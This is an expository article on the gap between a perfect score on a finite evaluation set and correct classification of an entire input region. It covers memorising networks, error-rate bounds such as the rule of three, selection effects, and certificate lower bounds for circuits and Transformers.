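# Zero Errors on an Evaluation Set and Correct Classification of a Whole Region

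## Correct on a sample and correct on a region

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a pair of coordinates, and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifier works on the input as a list of numbers, so each input is a point in a space with one dimension per number. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. Many classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. A layer's width is the number of units in it.

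The builders of a classifier want it to be correct on far more inputs than they can try. The *region* is the full set of inputs on which the classifier should be correct. It usually has infinitely many points, with one part for each class. An *evaluation set* is a finite collection of points from the region, each with its correct label, on which the builders score the classifier. A classifier that makes no errors on the evaluation set is *eval-perfect*. A classifier that gives the right label at every point of the region achieves *regional separation*, and it also scores 100% on the evaluation set.

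### Three claims of rising strength

The *error set*, written $E$, contains every point of the region that the classifier mislabels. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, paired this set with its probability $\mu(E)$, the chance that a point drawn from the data distribution falls inside it. That probability is the *error rate*. With these two notions, "the classifier makes no errors" can mean any of the following:

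- no point of the evaluation set lies in $E$;
- $\mu(E)$ is small, under some stated distribution;
- $E$ is empty.

An empty error set implies the other two claims, but neither of them implies that the error set is empty. A clean evaluation set does not guarantee a small error rate. When Gilmer's group found no errors in a very large random sample, they described the network's error rate as unknown, with only a statistical upper bound. An error rate of exactly zero also does not mean that $E$ is empty. A line segment has no area, so a classifier that is wrong only on a segment in the plane has an error rate of zero if points come uniformly from a region around it.

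In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, a 2025 position paper from Google DeepMind, György, Lattimore and colleagues draw the same distinctions in terms of loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss over the examples in hand corresponds to the score on a sample, and the expected loss under a distribution corresponds to the error rate. The largest loss over all inputs is zero only if the error set is empty. They use the term *exact learning* for trying to minimise this largest loss, and they note that it equals the largest expected loss over all possible distributions. Regional separation therefore amounts to an error rate of zero under every distribution on the region. A classifier with a low error rate under one distribution can have a completely different error rate under another.

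A claim can also fall between correctness on a sample and correctness on a whole region. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) starts from "probably approximately correct" statistical guarantees, which turn a near-zero error on a sample into a bound on the true error that holds with a stated confidence. It then takes into account the probability of a part of the input space where the network's error is known to be zero. If a classifier is right throughout a part that carries 90% of the probability, its error rate is at most 10%, even if it is wrong everywhere else. This does not rule out all errors, but it does establish correctness at infinitely many points, which a score on a sample cannot do by itself.

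All of this assumes that every point in the region has one correct label. That assumption is unproblematic for arithmetic or formal deduction. But György and colleagues concede that only data define the right answer in image and speech recognition. In those tasks, it may be unclear what it would mean for the error set to be empty.

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. The *margin* at a point is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive where the classifier is right and negative where it is wrong. Eval-perfect therefore means that the margin is positive at every sampled point, and regional separation means that it is positive at every point of the region.

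### Any finite set can have a perfect fit

Building a network for a sample is the quickest way to see that a clean sample does not imply an empty error set. *A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-Set Classification* (Hajnal, 2026) describes how to do this for any finite set of labelled points in which no point appears twice with different labels. The network's units use a step function, so each unit corresponds to a hyperplane (a line, if the inputs are points in the plane) and outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other.

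Take two classes, with a set $P$ of positive samples and a set $N$ of negative ones. The simplest version of the network has three layers:

1. The first layer has one unit for each pair of a positive and a negative sample. Its hyperplane runs between the two, for instance as their perpendicular bisector. Every input now becomes a string of zeros and ones, and no positive sample has the same string as a negative one.
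2. The second layer has one unit for each positive sample. It outputs 1 for that sample's string and 0 for every other string.
3. A single output unit computes an OR: it returns "positive" if any unit of the second layer is on.

This always works but takes $|P||N| + |P| + 1$ units, which is far too many for real data. Hajnal's practical method instead splits the data with a hyperplane and keeps splitting the parts until each holds a single class. Each split becomes a unit in the first layer, and each final part becomes a unit in the second. On the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the smallest single network he built this way had 567 units and labelled every training image correctly. He states that accuracy on other images is not an aim of the work.

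A small example on a line shows how such a network can misclassify points between the samples. Let the positive class be the interval from 0 to 3 and the negative class the interval from 4 to 6, with positive samples at 0 and 1 and negative samples at 4 and 6. The midpoints of the four positive-negative pairs are 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and they cut the line into five pieces. Both positive samples lie in the piece below 2, and both negative samples lie in the piece above 3.5. The three pieces in between contain no samples, so their strings match no unit in the second layer, and the network labels them negative. It classifies all four samples correctly, which is all the construction ensures, but misclassifies every point of the positive class between 2 and 3, a third of the class.

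This also works with the ReLU function, which most modern networks use instead of a step function and which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, cite an earlier result of Zhang and colleagues that a ReLU network with $2N + d$ parameters can produce any labelling of $N$ points in $d$ dimensions. For 60,000 images of MNIST's size, that is 120,784 parameters. Yang and Yang's own construction works like a look-up table. It projects the points onto a line and spreads them out so that their integer parts differ, packs those integers and the labels into long binary numbers, and then finds the entry that matches the input and returns its label. For a fixed input dimension, the number of parameters this takes grows roughly as the square root of $N$, unless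 the points are extremely close together or there are extremely many different labels. So a network with far fewer parameters than data points can still memorise them.

Networks built like this aren't deployed, but ordinary training can also produce a classifier that fits its sample and is wrong elsewhere. Martinetz, Linse and Martinetz (2024), in *Rethinking Generalization of Classifiers in Separable Classes Scenarios and Over-Parameterized Regimes*, drew points from a disc with two narrow wedges removed, so that a straight line through the centre could separate the two halves completely. They trained a linear classifier until it made no errors on its training points, and repeated this 10,000 times for each size of training set. With around 8 training points, a quarter of the runs ended with an error rate above 10% on fresh data, because lines other than the perfect one also fit the training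 points.

For any finite evaluation set, even a large one that the builders kept out of training, there is a classifier that is right everywhere and another that is right on the set but wrong elsewhere, and both get the same score. Eight points is very few, and with more data, classifiers that are wrong elsewhere get perfect scores less often. A set kept out of training also provides statistical information that a memorised set does not.

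### A disc, a ring and a strip

Two classes in the plane, taken from Christopher Olah's 2014 essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, illustrate the difference. Class A is the disc of radius 1/3 around the origin, and class B is the ring between radii 2/3 and 1. The region consists of the disc and the ring. The band between them belongs to neither class, so no label that a classifier gives there counts as an error.

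A simple classifier is correct on this whole region. It gives class A the score $1/2 - r$ and class B the score $r - 1/2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin, and returns the class with the higher score. It therefore returns A inside the circle of radius 1/2 and B outside it. Its margin is $1 - 2r$ on the disc and $2r - 1$ on the ring, which is more than 1/3 at every point of the region.

Suppose we change the classifier slightly so that it also returns A everywhere in a straight strip 0.01 wide, running right from the disc along the horizontal axis and out past the edge of the ring. The region labeled A is now shaped like a frying pan with a very thin handle. The classifier is still correct on the whole disc and almost the whole ring. Its error set is the part of the handle that crosses the ring.

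That piece is 1/3 long and 0.01 wide, so its area is about 0.0033. The area of the ring is $\pi(1 - 4/9) = 5\pi/9$, or about 1.745. The classifier therefore mislabels about 0.19% of the ring.

The same error set gives different error rates depending on where the points come from. If they fall uniformly over the ring, the error rate is 0.19%. If they fall uniformly over the disc and ring together, it drops to 0.16%, since the disc adds area without adding errors. If a coin toss picks the class first and a point then falls uniformly within that class, it is about 0.10%. If all the inputs in use come from the strip's part of the ring, the classifier is always wrong.

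This classifier gets a perfect score on any evaluation set with no point in the strip. A random sample has a fair chance of missing the strip unless it is large, but a fine enough grid will always hit it. The margins at the sampled points may not reveal the error either, because outside the strip the scores can be exactly those of the perfect classifier. Every sampled margin can then exceed 1/3 while the margin inside the strip is negative.

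The strip is one form that an unavoidable error can take, though it may look artificial. Olah claims in his essay that no network can classify these two classes without a layer of three or more units. Ren and Lim (2026) show in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* that networks of width two cannot classify them if their units apply a monotonic function, such as ReLU.

### Classes with a gap and classes that touch

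The perfect classifier depends on the gap of 1/3 between the disc and the ring. A classifier's *decision boundary* is the set of points where the top two scores tie. For the perfect classifier, it is the circle of radius 1/2, which lies in the empty band, 1/6 from each class. Many other boundaries would also separate the classes, including any circle around the origin with a radius between 1/3 and 2/3, or a square with its corners 0.6 from the centre, whose sides come no nearer to the centre than about 0.42.

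If the ring instead began at radius 1/3, the classes would touch, and every point on the circle of that radius would have points of both A and B arbitrarily close to it. A correct classifier's score for A minus its score for B is positive on A and negative on B, so if this difference varies continuously, it must be zero on the circle. The decision boundary must therefore run exactly along the circle, and the margins of correctly labelled points shrink towards zero as the points approach it. A boundary at radius 0.34 would mislabel about 0.5% of the enlarged ring. A finite ReLU network could not classify every point correctly, because its decision boundary in the plane consists of straight pieces and cannot follow a circle.

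Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, give an exact criterion for when a finite ReLU network can separate two whole classes *with positive margin*, meaning that for some fixed number $m > 0$ its output is at least $m$ on all of one class and at most $-m$ on all of the other. This is stricter than requiring a positive margin at each point, because it rules out margins that get arbitrarily close to zero. Such separation is possible exactly when finitely many closed convex sets can cover each class, with every covering set of one class a positive distance from every covering set of the other. A convex set contains the straight segment between any two of its points. When the criterion holds, two hidden layers (layers between input and output) are always enough.

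Five closed convex sets are enough to cover the disc and the ring. One is the disc with its edge, which is already convex. The other four are the smallest closed convex sets containing each quarter of the ring. These four sets come no closer than about 0.47 to the centre, which leaves a gap of roughly 0.14 between them and the disc.

For bounded classes, the criterion is equivalent to a positive distance between the two classes. A positive distance is not enough for unbounded classes. The even and odd integers are at distance 1 from each other, but any finite collection of intervals that covers all the even integers also contains odd ones, so no finite ReLU network separates them with positive margin.

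Liu and Yang's criterion determines whether a suitable network exists, but it doesn't test whether a particular trained network is suitable. The classifier with the strip works on the same two classes and the same empty band between them. Its boundary follows the circle of radius 1/2 nearly all the way round, then turns outward and crosses the ring twice, once along each long edge of the strip.

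## What zero errors says about the error rate

A random evaluation set can miss the strip entirely. The strip covers 0.191% of the ring, so a point drawn uniformly from the ring misses it with probability 0.99809, and 500 independent points all miss it with probability $0.99809^{500}$, or about 0.38. The faulty classifier is therefore eval-perfect on about 38% of evaluation sets with 500 points in the ring. Adding points in the disc doesn't change this probability. Lowering it to 5% takes about 1,570 points in the ring. With a million points there, the expected number of errors is about 1,900.

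This calculation starts from the size of the error set, which a tester doesn't know. The tester has only the result of zero errors and must infer which error rates could plausibly have produced it.

### The rule of three

If the error rate is $p$, then $n$ independent points all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The higher the error rate, the smaller this probability. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

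$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

A classifier with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of making no errors, so this value is a 95% upper limit on the error rate. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small, the limit is close to $3/n$. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

| Points tested, all correct | Exact 95% limit | $3/n$ | Limit as a frequency |
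| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% | 1 in 334 |
| 1,200 | 0.249% | 0.250% | 1 in 401 |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | 1 in 3,339 |
| 10 million | 0.00002996% | 0.00003% | 1 in 3.3 million |

For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9.

The rule comes from medical statistics. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some surgeons were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. If none of $n$ patients has a given complication, and $n$ is above 30, the risk of that complication could still be as high as $3/n$. They credited the formula to Hanley, who had published it with Lippman-Hand in 1983. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes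 the rule's origin as unknown.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that researchers should report classification results with the "test set bound". This bound is the exact formula above when there are no errors, and it can also be calculated for any other number of errors. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the zero-error limit to collections of prompts that test whether an AI model produces harmful output. The limit is 0.57% when none of 520 prompts produces harmful output, and 0.14% when none of 2,100 does.

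The more common way to compute an error bar fails at a perfect score because it uses the standard error $\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}$, where $\hat\theta$ is the observed accuracy, and this is then zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the resulting interval has zero width and wrongly suggests certainty. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, and considers the exact interval too wide in general. At a perfect score, the choice between Wilson and exact hardly matters. With 1,200 points, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval for the error rate ends at 0.32% and the exact one at 0.31%. Both are above the one-sided bound of 0.25% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for the upper end.

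The probability that the error rate lies below a 95% limit depends on a prior, a distribution of belief about the error rate before the test, so it need not be 95%. If every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, zero errors on 1,200 points give a 95% probability that the rate is below about 0.25%. Under Jeffreys's prior, another standard choice for someone who claims no prior knowledge, the figure is about 0.16%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites this kind of disagreement as a reason to put real information into the prior.

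### What the limit leaves open

$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ is positive for every $n$, so no number of error-free random points brings the limit to zero. If the strip were a billionth of a unit wide instead of a hundredth, it would cover about two ten-billionths of the ring, and a million random points would miss it 99.98% of the time. For any sample size, a strip can be thin enough that almost every sample misses it. If the error set has zero probability, as a line segment does, random points will almost surely never hit it.

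Whether such a small error set matters depends on how many inputs arrive and who picks them. Ten million clean tests are compatible with an error rate of three in ten million, which would produce 300 errors a day in a system that handles a billion inputs a day. Someone who looks for errors on purpose doesn't draw inputs at random, so the error rate doesn't predict how soon they will find one. To conclude that the error set is empty, a tester needs further knowledge, such as a restriction on which classifiers are possible. A proof of correctness on part of the region only tightens the statistical limit on the error rate, in proportion to that part's probability, according to *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*.

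The limit also holds only for the distribution that supplied the test points. Kaur proves this in a line by putting all the failures in a set that the test distribution almost never hits and that inputs in use almost always hit. A clean test then places no limit on the error rate in use. An assumption that links the two distributions can restore a limit. If no part of the region is more than five times as likely in use as in testing, the error rate in use is at most five times as high, so 1,200 clean points give a limit of 1.25%. But if all inputs in use come from the strip's part of the ring, that part is 524 times as likely as under uniform sampling. Multiplying the 0.6% limit from 500 clean points by 524 gives more than 100%, so it doesn't limit the error rate in use.

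The two distributions differ in practice. Kaur compared two collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur notes that the test prompts could still resemble real attacks.

The test points may also not be independent. Test sets often contain groups of near-copies, such as prompts written from one template, and a classifier that gets one of them right will probably get the others right. The standard correction, which Kaur calls a first-order heuristic, divides $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the group size and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. If 1,200 points come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 353 independent points, and the limit rises from 0.25% to 0.85%. An error can also go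 unnoticed if its label in the evaluation set is wrong in the same way as the classifier.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

The rule of three assumes that the tester chose one classifier before scoring it. Suppose a team trains 30 classifiers, each with an error rate of 0.25%, scores them all on the same 1,200 points and reports one that made no errors. Each classifier has a 5% chance of making no errors. If their error sets lie in different places, so that the scores are nearly independent, the chance that at least one makes no errors is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. Zero errors from the best of the 30 is therefore weak evidence of an error rate below 0.25%.

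The correction adds up the chances. A candidate with an error rate above $L$ passes with probability at most $(1-L)^n$, so the chance that any such candidate among $k$ passes is at most $k(1-L)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$L = 1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{k}\right)^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(k/0.05)}{n}.$$

With 1,200 points, the limit is 0.25% for one candidate and 0.53% for thirty. It grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, reaching about 0.8% for a thousand and 1.4% for a million. The count must include candidates that the team scored and threw away. The candidates do not need equal shares of the 5%. If a team chooses a favourite in advance and gives it half, the favourite's limit is $\ln(40)/1200$, or 0.31%, however many others share the rest.

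Teams often use the evaluation set during training as well. In *early stopping*, they score the network at intervals and keep the version that does best. If the evaluation set only affects when training stops, the full run would produce the same versions whatever points the set contains, and $k$ is the number of those versions. For 200 versions and 1,200 points, the limit is 0.69%.

Tuning raises the limit further, because the team uses each score to decide what to train next. With different evaluation points, it would have seen different scores and trained different classifiers, and $k$ must count all of these. A score on 1,200 points can take 1,201 values, so after nine rounds of feedback there are up to $1201^9$ possible classifiers in the tenth round. In the worst case, where every possible sequence of scores leads to a different classifier, the formula gives a limit of about 5.6%, compared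 with 0.44% for ten candidates fixed in advance. Scoring the final classifier once on fresh points brings the limit back to 0.25%.

Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) uses machine learning competitions as its example of this problem, since competitors can submit repeatedly and see each score on the same held-out data. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied over a hundred competitions on Kaggle. They compared the public rankings, which used the same data throughout, with final rankings on data used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The worst case therefore seems to be rare, but this is less reassuring for perfect scores than for ordinary ones. A drop of 0.3 percentage points on fresh data may be insubstantial in a competition, yet it is larger than 0.25%, the upper bound on the error rate after zero errors on 1,200 examples.

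Choosing when to stop testing has a similar effect. If a team with a single classifier at 0.25% draws a new set of 1,200 points whenever the last one produced an error, it has the same 79% chance of a clean set within 30 attempts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a limit that stays valid however often the tester looks at the results and whenever testing stops. The limit is on the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen, since developers can often fix the kinds they have seen. The paper also proves that this probability eventually falls to zero if the possible outputs are countable, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Without that condition, new kinds of failure could keep appearing at a rate that never approaches zero.

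### What fraction of fitted classifiers are bad

So far the evidence has come from points kept out of training. Martinetz and colleagues asked what zero errors on the training set itself imply about the error rate. They consider the set $\mathcal{H}$ of all classifiers that a learner could produce, and the subset $\mathcal{H}_0$ of perfect classifiers, which have an error rate of zero. A classifier is bad if its error rate is at least $\varepsilon$.

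A bad classifier fits $n$ random training points with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the average number of bad classifiers that fit is at most $|\mathcal{H}|-|\mathcal{H}_0|$ times that. The perfect ones always fit. Dividing one by the other shows that, among the classifiers with no training errors, the average fraction that are bad is at most

$$R(1-\varepsilon)^n, \qquad R = \frac{|\mathcal{H}| - |\mathcal{H}_0|}{|\mathcal{H}_0|}.$$

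The formula depends on how rare the perfect classifiers are, not on the number of parameters. For straight lines through the centre of their disc with two wedges removed, Martinetz and colleagues put $R$ at 98, so about one line in a hundred is perfect. The formula requires about 60 training points to keep the average fraction with an error rate above 10% down to a quarter. A classical bound needs 363 because it has to rule out every bad line at once. With 65-parameter curves instead of lines, the classical figure rose to 8,592, but the number of points needed in their runs rose only from about 8 to about 16.

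The result assumes that the training points are independent draws, the classes don't overlap, and the learner can produce a perfect classifier. To turn the fraction into a probability of ending up with a bad classifier, Martinetz and colleagues also assume that the learner is equally likely to produce any classifier that fits. They assume this because they lack further knowledge, but real training methods are more likely to produce some classifiers than others. A method that tends to produce wide margins might have a lower chance of producing a bad classifier, while the look-up constructions that memorise a sample show that a method can also produce a bad one every time.

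Fitting the training data gives a low error rate only if a good classifier is available. With ten classes and labels assigned at random, for example, every classifier has an error rate of 90% on new data, so all of those that fit are bad, however large the training set. Real images fall somewhere in between. Martinetz and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, until the networks made no training errors. For the best of the four designs they tried, a curve fitted to the error rates on new pictures levels off at 6.7%.

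Even when all the assumptions hold, the result is about error rates and does not show that the error set is empty. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the bound approaches $R$, which is 98 in the example with lines. A fraction can never exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. By this formula, keeping the average fraction of lines with an error rate above one in a million below 5% would take about 7.6 million training points.

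### When a low error rate is enough

For many uses, an upper limit on the error rate is enough. If a machine that reads postcodes gets 10,000 random ones right, its owner can conclude, at 95% confidence, that it misreads the postcode on fewer than one letter in 3,000, and can compare the cost of those errors with the cost of sorting by hand. The choice between the machine and hand sorting depends almost not at all on whether the machine would always misread some strange handwriting.

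Engineers also state safety requirements this way. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) expresses the required quality of a safety-related AI system as a maximum failure probability $p_0$ and calculates how many random tests would support it. Demanding zero errors is not obviously the best way to test such a requirement. For $p_0 = 0.1\%$, about 3,000 points with no errors are enough, but a classifier with half the permitted error rate would pass that test only 22% of the time. A test of 7,750 points that allows up to three errors supports the same limit, and the same classifier would pass it 46% of the time.

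A clean run of 520 prompts is strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with half the failure rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean run shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3.

The 95% limit can also be too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that this excess caution compounds when someone combines several such limits. If a system has ten classifiers and each makes no errors on its own 1,200 points, adding the ten limits gives a total error rate of up to 2.5%. But the probability that all ten make no errors is about $e^{-1200t}$, where $t$ is the sum of their error rates, and this drops below 5% once $t$ exceeds 0.25%. The joint limit on $t$ is therefore 0.25%, the same as the limit for one classifier.

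## How many examples it would take to certify a classifier

A tester who knows something about the classifier can sometimes prove it correct everywhere from a few examples. Suppose the tester knows that a classifier for the disc and the ring returns A inside some circle around the origin and B outside it, but doesn't know the circle's radius. If the classifier returns A at one point on the disc's edge and B at one point on the ring's inner edge, the radius lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so the classifier is right at every point of the region.

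The classifier with the strip passes the same test unless the second point lies in the strip. The proof is still valid, because the tester had assumed that the classifier was a plain circle. What a set of examples can prove depends on which other classifiers could have given the same answers.

### Certificates and teaching sets

The *hypothesis class* $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all classifiers that the tester considers possible, and the *target* $f$ is one that labels the whole region correctly. A set of labelled examples is a certificate for $f$ if every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ that agrees with $f$ on those examples also agrees with it on the rest of the region. The certificate size is the number of examples in the smallest such set. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) uses this definition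 for finite regions. A finite region always has a certificate, because the set of all its points with their correct labels is one. An infinite region may have no finite certificate.

The idea comes from work on teaching in the early 1990s. Most learning theory assumed random examples, but Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied a helpful teacher who picks them. They informally describe the *teaching dimension* of a class as the minimum number of examples the teacher must reveal to identify any target in the class. A set of examples that identifies a target in this way is also a certificate for it.

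Thresholds on a line show how much the choice of examples matters. A threshold classifier returns 0 up to some point and 1 from there on. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) gives an error rate of around $1/n$ after $n$ random examples, which a learner who chooses the points to be labelled can reduce to around $1/2^n$. A teacher needs only two examples, which on a grid of 1,000 points are the last point labelled 0 and the first point labelled 1.

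If the class also includes every threshold classifier with one grid point relabelled, a certificate for the same target needs all 1,000 points. If it left one out, a classifier that is wrong only at that point would still match the target at all the others.

### The disjoint-disagreement principle

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis turn this observation into a general lower bound. Let $g_1, \dots, g_K$ be wrong classifiers in the class, and let $E_i$ be the error set of $g_i$. If none of these error sets is empty and no two of them overlap, every certificate has at least $K$ examples. The proof is short:

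1. An example rules out $g_i$ only if its point lies in $E_i$, because $g_i$ gives the right label everywhere else.
2. The error sets don't overlap, so a point lies in at most one of them, and each example rules out at most one of the wrong classifiers.
3. Fewer than $K$ examples therefore leave at least one $g_i$ that agrees with all of them.
4. That $g_i$ is wrong somewhere, since its error set isn't empty, so the examples are not a certificate.

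The bound holds no matter how the tester picks the examples. Even a tester with a complete list of the $K$ wrong classifiers needs one example for each.

Suppose the class for the disc and the ring contains every circle classifier, with or without one strip 0.01 wide running outwards in any direction. At the ring's inner edge, such a strip covers an angle of about 0.015 radians, so 418 strips fit without overlapping. Each must contain an example, so a certificate needs at least 418 examples. The true number is close to this, because 419 evenly spaced points on the inner edge hit every possible strip. If strips can be arbitrarily thin, any number of them fit side by side, so no finite set of examples is a certificate.

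### One extra gate

A few hundred examples is manageable, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The main theorem of Back de Luca and Fountoulakis concerns *threshold circuits*, whose inputs are strings of $n$ bits. Each gate takes a weighted sum of bits and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set value. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

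Take any function that some circuit with $s$ gates and depth at most $d$ computes, where $d$ is at least 2. Against the class of all circuits with $s+1$ gates and the same depth limit, every certificate for this function has at least $2^t$ examples, for any $t$ from 1 to $n$. To prove this, choose $t$ of the input bits. They can take $2^t$ patterns, and the inputs that share a pattern form a block. Each block gives one faulty circuit:

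1. Add a gate that outputs 1 only on the block. It adds the chosen bits that should be 1, subtracts those that should be 0, and compares the result with the number of 1s in the pattern. For the pattern 1, 0, 1 the test is $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 \geq 2$, which no other pattern passes.
2. Connect this gate to the output gate with a weight so large that it overrides all the other inputs to that gate. The circuit now gives a fixed answer on the block and its old answer everywhere else.
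3. Fix the answer at 0 or 1, whichever is wrong on at least half of the block.

The new gate feeds directly into the output gate, so the circuit stays within the depth limit. The error sets don't overlap because the blocks don't, and the principle gives the bound.

For $t = 20$ there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ faulty circuits. If the inputs have 40 bits, each is wrong on at least 524,288 of about 1.1 trillion inputs, or roughly one in 2.1 million. At least 48,576 of the faulty circuits would pass a test of a million examples, even if the tester chose the examples to rule out as many as possible. If the examples are random, a given circuit that is wrong on one in 2.1 million inputs has about a 62% chance of passing them all.

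With $t = n$, every block is a single input, and the only certificate is the complete list of inputs. This can happen even if the function had a small certificate before the class grew. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis give the example of a function that is 1 if exactly one input bit is on or if all of them are. A circuit with two gates can compute it. For 20 bits, its smallest certificate against all other two-gate circuits has 232 examples, namely every input with 0, 1, 2, 19 or 20 bits on. Against circuits with three gates, its smallest certificate contains all 1,048,576 inputs.

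Every finite class contains at least one function with a small certificate. You can find one by choosing an input on which the remaining candidates disagree, keeping the smaller group that agrees on its label, and repeating until one candidate is left. Each round adds one example to the certificate and removes at least half of the candidates, so the certificate needs at most $\log_2|\mathcal{H}|$ examples. But the procedure determines which function is left, so it doesn't guarantee a small certificate for a function chosen in advance.

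The theorem depends on how much larger a circuit must be to detect one pattern and override its output for that pattern. If the AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs, this takes two extra gates and one extra level of depth. If each gate can have only two inputs, it takes up to $2t+2$ extra gates, or 42 for $t = 20$.

### One extra attention head

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can also gain this ability from a small addition. A Transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input and updates these lists layer by layer. Its *attention heads* move information between positions. Each head scores the positions and averages the information they hold, giving more weight to higher scores. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis analyse a version with limited numerical precision and hard attention, in which a head averages only the positions that tie for the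 highest score. Adding one head to the last layer and six numbers to each list gives the same bound of $2^t$ examples for every function the original design could compute.

The extra head does the same job as the extra gate. Four of the six numbers mark whether a position is outside the chosen $t$ positions, matches the pattern there, or doesn't match it. The head scores these cases 0, 1 and 2. If any chosen bit doesn't match, the head averages only the mismatched positions, which hold a 0. If all the chosen bits match, it averages only the matching positions, which hold a 1. The other two numbers carry the result to the output, where it overrides the original answer.

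Both theorems cover every function in the enlarged class, including functions that training might never produce. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier in practice. However, some Transformers they trained to recognise correct additions passed all their checks and still made errors on other inputs.

### Allowing a few errors

A tester might accept a weaker certificate that rules out only classifiers with more than $R$ errors in the whole region. For the circuits and Transformers above, the lower bound of $2^t$ examples still holds if $R$ is below $2^{n-t-1}$, because every faulty function then has more than $R$ errors. With 40-bit inputs and up to 1,000 errors allowed, $t$ can be as large as 29, so the certificate needs at least 537 million examples.

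A fixed error rate is much easier to certify. If every classifier that fits the examples may be wrong on up to 0.1% of the inputs, the construction only shows that the tester needs at least 256 examples, however long the inputs are. The union bound used for the choice between several candidates also gives an upper bound when applied to the whole class $\mathcal{H}$. If $|\mathcal{H}|(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is below 1, some set of $m$ examples rules out every classifier with an error rate above $\varepsilon$, so about $\ln|\mathcal{H}|/\varepsilon$ examples are enough. For circuits whose number of gates is polynomial in $n$, this number is also polynomial in $n$.

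But 0.1% of all 40-bit inputs is 1.1 billion inputs. All 1,048,576 faulty circuits for $t = 20$ meet this standard, since each is wrong on fewer than one input in a million.

György and colleagues found a similar gap for learning. In their worst-case example, $d^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the average loss below $1/d$. But any learner that finds the exact labelling with probability at least one half needs on the order of $2^d$ samples, which is essentially every input. For $d = 20$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 400 samples compared with about a million.

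### Right on the data but unstable next to it

In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) consider what happens to a network's answers when its data points move slightly. They assume two classes in an $n$-dimensional cube, with points of different classes at least $\delta$ apart. The network has ReLU or similar units, with at least $2n$ in its first layer, and a threshold at the output.

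For a large family of such data distributions, they prove that some network makes no errors on the training or test data but is unstable on nearly half of those points. With 10,000 data points, for instance, the probability that at least 4,800 are unstable is at least 99.97%. An arbitrarily small change to an unstable point can change its label, and a small change in a random direction does so with probability at least $1 - 1/2^n$.

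The theorem relies on data that lie exactly on the network's decision boundary. The network returns 1 inside an $n$-dimensional cube and on its surface, and 0 outside. A data point at a corner of the cube therefore gets the label 1. After a small random move, the point is still in the cube only if it moved inwards along every axis, which has probability $1/2^n$.

Whether the changed labels are errors depends on the region. If the region contains only points that the data distribution can produce, this network may have no errors in it. If the region also contains a small neighbourhood around each data point, where every point has that data point's label, the network misclassifies most of the neighbourhood for nearly half the data points.

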